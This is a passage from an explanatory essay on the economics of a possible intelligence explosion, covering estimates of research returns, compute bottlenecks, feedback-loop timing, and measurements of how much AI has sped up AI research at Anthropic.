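Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets the overall scale. The exponent λ accounts for effort wasted by working in parallel, such as when two teams try the same idea. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 1.68 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fixed team's growth rate drops by 29 percent each time software efficiency doubles.

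With a fixed number of human researchers, growth always slows down. But if AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on the software. A company with a stock of chips C can run C × A researchers, because software that is twice as efficient allows twice as many copies. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β),

where k combines δ with the fixed stock of chips. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is k × A^(λ − β). It rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1.

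When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, the equation holds only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Software then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort, so λ/β is the same r as before. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the years when people did all the research.

Some papers use r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for λ/β. The exponent passes 1 exactly when λ/β does, but the two otherwise differ. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, for example, λ/β is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.25.

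The table shows how long software would take to improve by various amounts, starting in each case from a growth rate that would double its efficiency in a year if the rate stayed constant.

| Increase in efficiency | r = 1.5 (λ 0.75, β 0.5) | r = 1 (λ equals β) | r = 0.75 (λ 0.45, β 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.7 years | 10 years | 17 years |
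| 1 million times | 5.6 years | 20 years | 67 years |
| Infinite | 5.8 years | Never | Never |

With r at 1.5, the solution is A = (1 − 0.25kt)^(−4), where k is ln 2, or 0.693. The bracket reaches zero after 1 / (0.25 × 0.693) = 5.8 years, and A becomes infinite. With r at 0.75, growth slows to 1000^(−0.15), or about 35 percent of its initial rate, by the time software is 1,000 times as efficient.

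The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but the model would take 14 years to reach infinity.

Progress that eventually fizzles could also be very fast at first, because many copies of the first AI able to do all the research could work at once. According to Forethought, chips that can train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, or soon millions. If these copies cut the time for the first doubling of software efficiency to one month and r was 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still become about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

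### Estimates of r

Forethought collected estimates from several kinds of software, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

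The most relevant estimate is for image recognition, where the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field and got a central estimate for r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

A count of researchers is a rough measure of effort because it gives a professor and a new student equal weight and misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The estimate also concerns the cost of training a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running each one. The figure for algorithms in general is even less reliable. It divides a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

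Forethought then adjusted the estimates. Companies also improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it better tools and instructions, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Newer models can also do things that older ones couldn't, no matter how much was spent on running them, which might double r again. Forethought's best guess was therefore between 1 and 4. But all the past progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing, so Forethought cut its guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stays fixed. These adjustments are judgements, and any one of them could move r across the threshold.

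A more recent review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. The review's many authors include Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Eth and Davidson, so it isn't independent of the earlier estimates.

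### Better researchers or more of them

The standard equation accounts for the number of researchers but not their ability. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this has the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

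Tadepalli therefore separated two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, a company gets a huge number of AI workers, but their progress is limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the workforce doesn't grow, and the same chips have to cover more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own r, and acceleration requires both to be above 1.

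The people who do the remaining tasks set a ceiling on total research. If AI does a share s of the tasks and has unlimited chips, research output can rise by at most a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ)).

In this version of Jones and Tonetti's formula, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and σ again measures how easily one task can make up for another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, automating half the tasks could raise research output about sixfold, and automating 90 percent could raise it about 370-fold. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, automating 90 percent would raise it only 27-fold. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but growth can still accelerate if the human share shrinks fast enough.

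To estimate progress in capability, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli also had to assume how many research tasks are long.

| Kind of progress | Estimated return | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
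| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

When Tadepalli drew each input's value at random from its range of uncertainty, growth accelerated in 49 percent of the draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them. The largest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving now. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Growth accelerated in 85 percent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

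On present evidence, the odds that AI research will speed up faster than it gets harder are close to even, mainly because nobody outside the AI companies has good figures on how fast they have progressed recently. The calculation also leaves out the computing power that research uses, and including it could only make acceleration look harder.

### A million researchers and one set of chips

AI researchers learn most of what they know from experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested. Critics of the intelligence explosion think this shortage of chips would stop it.

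Whether they are right depends on how well careful thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the conditions for acceleration when the supply of chips is fixed. In the paper, σ measures how easily thinking and computing can replace each other.

| Value of σ | What acceleration requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
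| Exactly 1 | r above 1 divided by the weight of thinking in research |
| Below 1 | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

When σ is exactly 1 and thinking has a weight of one-third, for example, r has to be above 3. None of the estimates Chan and colleagues cite is that high. When σ is below 1, the requirement is so strong that if it were met, human researchers alone could produce runaway growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

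They estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Their 27 observations run up to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If the relative price of computing halves and a company responds by more than doubling its computing per employee, then computing is a good substitute for people and σ is above 1.

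By this test σ was 2.58. Computing per employee rose sixfold each time its relative price halved, so a shortage of computing power would not hold research back much.

But leading models also grew enormously over the decade, and researchers might learn little about a model thousands of times larger from an experiment that was informative in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second economic model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Computation got cheaper, but the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing. People who spend more of their budget on something as it gets more expensive usually have no good substitute for it, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero,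 and a σ of zero would mean that additional thinking is useless without additional experiments.

The two models give opposite answers because the same spending looks like a response to a falling price in one and a rising price in the other. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates in several ways.

| Data | σ with raw computing | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
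| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. The estimate for raw computing therefore depends on how they calculated the price of computing.

The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a deeper problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used to train its models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every company and year. Only the number of employees can then respond to prices, and the data on employees don't separate researchers from sales staff. An estimate near zero may therefore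 reflect the assumption more than how AI research works.

The companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their computing. Until then, there are other reasons to doubt both extremes. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing, so researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. More efficient software also reduces the computing needed for an experiment of a given size, although this doesn't help if the leading models grow just as fast. However, Forethought notes that each jump in computing power may have opened up a new set of easy discoveries, because nobody had worked at that scale before. If so, researchers with a fixed set of chips would use up the easy discoveries and get no new ones.

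Even if computing does limit research, the limit may be high. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that under one standard formula, with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. If thinking and computing have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ / (1 − σ)). It drops to two times when σ is 0.5 and to 1.35 times, which would hardly be noticeable, when σ is 0.3.

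AI companies could run short of data as well as chips. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of new text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Companies already get around this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can produce its own attempts and a computer can check them. Much of AI research allows similar checks, since a researcher can change a program and measure whether it runs faster. Results in biology are harder to check because cells take days to grow.

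### How long each turn of the loop takes

Another weakness of the equation for A is that it treats improvement as continuous. In the last months before infinity, software doubles every week, then every hour, then every second, and each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can do any research.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, examines what happens when each turn of the loop takes time. It compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps.

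If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is always finite. The curve can become extremely steep, but it never has a vertical asymptote, a point in time at which the quantity becomes infinite.

The case with r at 1.5 shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the software improves only once every three months, and each time by the amount that the current growth rate would add in that period:

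new A = A + 0.25 × 0.693 × A^1.25.

After five and three-quarter years, when the continuous version is about to reach infinity, efficiency has risen about 1,000-fold. After seven and a half years, it has risen more than a millionfold, and each generation is five times as efficient as the one before. Growth like this eventually overtakes any exponential curve, but it never becomes infinite. A three-month step is realistic, since Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take that long or longer.

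A vertical asymptote is possible only if the generations keep getting shorter, and quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, about 80 fit into the first five years and about 12,000 into the first ten, but no finite period contains infinitely many.

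The size of each improvement matters much less than how quickly the generations follow one another. However large the improvements are, progress can reach infinity within four years only if infinitely many generations fit into that time. If they do, adding the same small amount each time is enough. Timing mattered similarly in Fermi's reactor, where a few delayed neutrons slowed the whole reaction.

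AI companies could shorten their generations. In an example from Forethought's earlier paper, a company could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need no new training. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that these quick improvements would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same, and that every kind of loop probably has some minimum length. For example, new chip-making methods take decades, and better training methods take months.

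According to the paper, an intelligence explosion would therefore most plausibly go through several phases. Software first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, each generation of software takes less time to develop and the growth rate climbs. Once that time can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it later levels off as the software approaches some limit.

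This makes runaway acceleration less likely, but progress could still be fast and dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did at the earlier pace.

It also limits what anyone can learn from a short record. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Under the standard equation, these rising growth rates would mean that the measure was on course to become infinite by some date. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would stay finite at every date. An estimate of r slightly above 1 is similarly weak evidence, because r can change as the software improves and must eventually fall as the software nears its limits. The paper suggests that governments could require AI companies to report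 how long their generations take, especially the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

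## How much faster intellectual work has become so far

An activity has to progress about eight times as fast to grow by 70 percent a year instead of 7 percent (ln 1.7 / ln 1.07 ≈ 7.8), which means doubling its pace three times. Estimates of how much AI has sped up intellectual work range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, partly because people have measured different things.

AI can make answers cheaper, say ten cents instead of a dollar, and projects faster, say a month instead of a year. Neither guarantees faster progress across a whole field, which was the question at the symposium. Cheaper answers speed up a project only if its team had too few of them before, and a faster project speeds up its field only if other researchers can use the results.

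### The falling price of an answer

The cost-effectiveness of AI has improved much faster than the symposium's rate of 70 percent a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a dollar buys twice as many answers every 3.2 months, compared with every 16 months at the symposium's rate. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

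Better chips explain only a little of this. Their performance per dollar has been rising by about 49 percent a year, which leaves a factor of almost nine to be explained by more efficient software, smaller models and changes in profit margins.

The estimate covers only questions that AI could already answer. A chemist who asks 500 such questions a month would have paid $150 at the old price and would pay 20 cents at the new one. This 750-fold drop in price saves the chemist $149.80 a month, but it doesn't lead to 750 times as many discoveries.

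Sales give a rough idea of whether customers are finding more uses for AI. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Nobody knows how much more intellectual work customers got, because many switched to better and more expensive models. If they had bought only answers of a fixed quality, eight times the spending at a thirteenth of the price would have meant about 100 times as many answers.

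The growth rate is also rising partly because of averaging. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth speeds up.

### Proofs in days

Some of the largest speed-ups of whole projects have come in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Every step of a computer-checked proof has to be written in a formal language that a program can verify. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

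A month later, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

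In 2012, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished checking one 255-page part of that classification after six years of work. Axiom's agents checked a proof about 60 times as long in about a ninetieth of the time, although they started with better software and much larger libraries of checked mathematics.

Both projects checked proofs that people had already found. AI has also helped find new proofs, including the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

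AI scores on mathematics tests have risen so fast that they have stopped being useful for measuring progress. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version 14 months later. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated because scores had almost no room left to rise.

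None of this measures how fast mathematics as a field is growing, because mathematicians still have to understand each new proof and work out where else its methods apply.

### Choosing experiments

In most other fields, researchers have to run experiments and decide which ones are worth doing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI makes these choices on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it, so that a model couldn't score well through programming skill alone.

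Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, paid them to read up on their problem beforehand, and gave them the same AI programmer and computing limit. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. It would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took an expert 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

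The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has improved more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no statistically significant acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because research on a hard problem slows down as the easy gains run out. For example, if each doubling of computing adds one point to a score, a researcher who is twice as efficient finishes only one point higher.

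The table converts these figures to annual growth.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in using experiments, since December 2025 (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 1,500% | 3 months |
| Answers per dollar at a given benchmark score (Epoch AI) | 1,200% | 3.2 months |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, early 2026 (Todd) | 700% | 4 months |
| Efficiency in using experiments, 2023 to December 2025 (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 81% | 14 months |
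| Quality of final results on the same problems (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 77% | 14.6 months |
| The symposium's rate for computing (Foresight Institute) | 70% | 16 months |

The 77 percent figure is the closest match to the symposium's rate, but its 95 percent range runs from 32 to 169 percent. The figure also measures how fast AI improves at eight research problems, not how fast the research itself advances.

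### Surveys and lines of code

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers thought AI had made them faster.

AI has improved a lot since then, and METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to measure the effect. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial's results are unreliable. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't tell how long a task took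 when a programmer had several AI agents working at once.

AI companies have used staff surveys instead. Anthropic cited one in a February 2026 report, where it argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In a review published that May, METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, was framed in a leading way and offered answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence.

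By October, Anthropic's employees were estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They gave these estimates in informal Slack polls, by clicking on emoji. The figure was double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to a gain of the same size for the company.

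Lines of code are easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors each added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. But coding is only part of research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results. A simple economic model combines the two as

research = √(code × other work).

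If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research rises by √8, or 2.8 times.

This model lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, such as one hour of coding and one of thinking for every idea, even instant coding would only double the number of ideas. The amount of code would also double at most, so it could never rise eightfold. Researchers must therefore be producing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, including tests of ideas that were once too much trouble to try and charts that aren't needed.

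AI also tends to use more lines of code for the same job. In METR's early trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The table shows how much this could matter. Its last column also accounts for the computing that AI research needs, giving researchers' work a weight of 0.55 and a fixed supply of computing a weight of 0.45.

| Assumption about the extra code | Useful code | Researchers' output | Pace of AI progress |
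|---|---|---|---|
| Each line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Half of what remains is also nearly useless | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

These figures could be too low, because they leave out any help AI gives with reading, planning or interpreting results. With the same weights, researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If they really were 12 times as productive, progress would be nearly four times as fast.

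### How fast one company is progressing

The best evidence on the pace of a whole research programme comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing, hiring and AI use, and holding about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

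The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR knew when each of these had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public ones (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thinks including them matters a great deal. The public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old pace, but the unreleased ones make that harder to believe.

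Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions would change METR's estimate to anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, the recent pace would also look more impressive.

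Based on all the evidence, most of the METR team estimated about twice the old pace for tasks with a clear definition of success, and said they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or three times. Twice the pace would be one of the three doublings needed to go from 7 to 70 percent annual growth, although AI was already improving far faster than 7 percent a year.

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 / 1.2). The rest of the speed-up might come from changes such as hiring, which one researcher named as probably the biggest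 factor. Another told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more.

Anthropic's figures on automation suggest a speed-up similar to METR's estimate. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale on which AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a brief instruction, with people overseeing. Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's measured research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. By the formula for partly automated research, fully automating 26 percent of the tasks could multiply research output by at most 1.5 to 2.2, depending on how easily one task can make up for another. The match is partly luck, since people still oversee those tasks, AI also helps with most of the others, and experiments need chips as well as researchers.

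### What Anthropic kept back

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where the missing evidence mattered, but wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

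Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern about the methods behind the speed-up, but a weaker reason to withhold a simple measure of its size.

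Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and the company has been close to it for months. Its public report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

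On November 10, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company had published a document about its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, only a day earlier. That document said the model probably hadn't met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

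METR saw no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of faster progress is a short record to extrapolate from, and it doesn't show that r is above 1.

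### Open-ended problems and slow experiments

METR's estimate covers clearly specified tasks, and much of research isn't clearly specified. According to Bot Mutiny, AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the entries that models had submitted. Most of the entries tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained a component new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs didn't contain one either. But the human experts' entries also had no new components, so these problems may not require much invention.

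Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method for four of the problems, so that the models had to decide what counted as progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had known how the scoring worked.

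Models also made mistakes that a careful scientist would avoid. The best human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can help solve a problem that had been unsolved for 167 years. But Riemann had already chosen the problem, and a proof is either valid or not. Jaffe and Sherburn's test also supplied the problems, so it couldn't show whether AI is good at choosing them.

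In some fields, most of the delay comes from waiting for results. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three to find and seven to test in animals and people. If AI could find it instantly, the drug would arrive about 1.4 times as fast. For the drug to arrive eight times as fast, finding and testing it would have to take 15 months in total, and some trials have to follow patients for longer than that. Similarly, Oak Ridge's AI-guided microscope still took more than a minute and a half for each move.

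Such a field can speed up even if each project takes as long as before, provided more of them succeed. If better design raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs. An eightfold increase would require eight in ten to pass.

These fields also have to keep improving as new ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for crop seeds fell by 5 percent a year. At that rate, a one-time doubling of research effort would offset only about 14 years of decline.

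## What the speed of manufacturing means for self-improving AI

AI research depends on experiments too, and they run on chips that somebody has to manufacture. How much this slows self-improvement depends on how AI improves AI. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and tools, so the same chips do more. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies that design chips (such as Nvidia), manufacture them (TSMC) or build the machines that print their circuits (ASML), so each new chip does more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip plants, so there are more chips.

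| Loop | Time for one turn at present | What it needs from the physical world | r | Odds that it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Days for a new tool, three months or more for a large training run | Existing chips and electricity | About 1 | 50% |
| Chip technology | One to three years for a new generation of chips, decades for a new manufacturing method | Test chips, then plants that can make the new design | Up to about 4 | 65% |
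| Chip production | Several years for a new plant | Robots, buildings, machinery, materials and power | At least 1 | 80% |

The last two columns are Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates. Chip technology has the highest r but not the best odds, because many experts think today's chips are approaching physical limits. For chip production, r is 1 even before anyone improves the robots, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Better robots would raise r, and scarcer ore would lower it.

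Two feedback loops that wouldn't accelerate alone can accelerate together, because their r values add up. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip technology, the total is 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for those two loops combined and 90 percent for all three.

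Growth can accelerate and still be slow. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Similarly, the chip production loop is the most likely of the three to accelerate, but it also takes the longest to complete a cycle.

### Software progress on a fixed set of chips

To see how far the fastest loop could go alone, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated it in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the company's research labour by 900, but its supply of chips stays fixed from then on. Each run draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

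| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Return to parallel research, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Possible gain in training efficiency before the ceiling | 10⁶ times | 10¹¹ times | 10¹⁶ times |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share the chips. In one of Forethought's calculations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5 (30^0.5), for a total of 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

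After each doubling of software, the time needed for the next one is

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative, so each doubling takes less time than the last. As software improves, r falls steadily, and it reaches zero at the ceiling.

The upper limit on training efficiency is the least certain input. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to do all the research will take about 10²⁸ calculations to train, while a person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. Forethought thinks a further gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times might be possible, since people learn from limited and badly organised material and spend much of their lives on other things. It calls this second estimate guesswork. The largest measured gain in training efficiency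 it could find was about 100-fold, over three years.

With every input at its median, software would at first double every 11 days, whereas Forethought estimates that it has doubled every three months in recent years. By a rough calculation, the doubling time would shrink to about nine days and then lengthen as r dropped below 1. Software would double a little over 30 times in the first year, equal to about eight years of software progress at the recent pace. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing, so this would equal about four years of overall AI progress.

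| Progress at the recent overall pace | Odds that it takes a year or less | Odds that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Getting from GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs, to ChatGPT took three years. Six years of progress would equal a millionfold increase in the computing used for training. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that this might let a company run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each more capable and thinking four times as fast. By that estimate, a company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts would end up with 30 million superhuman ones.

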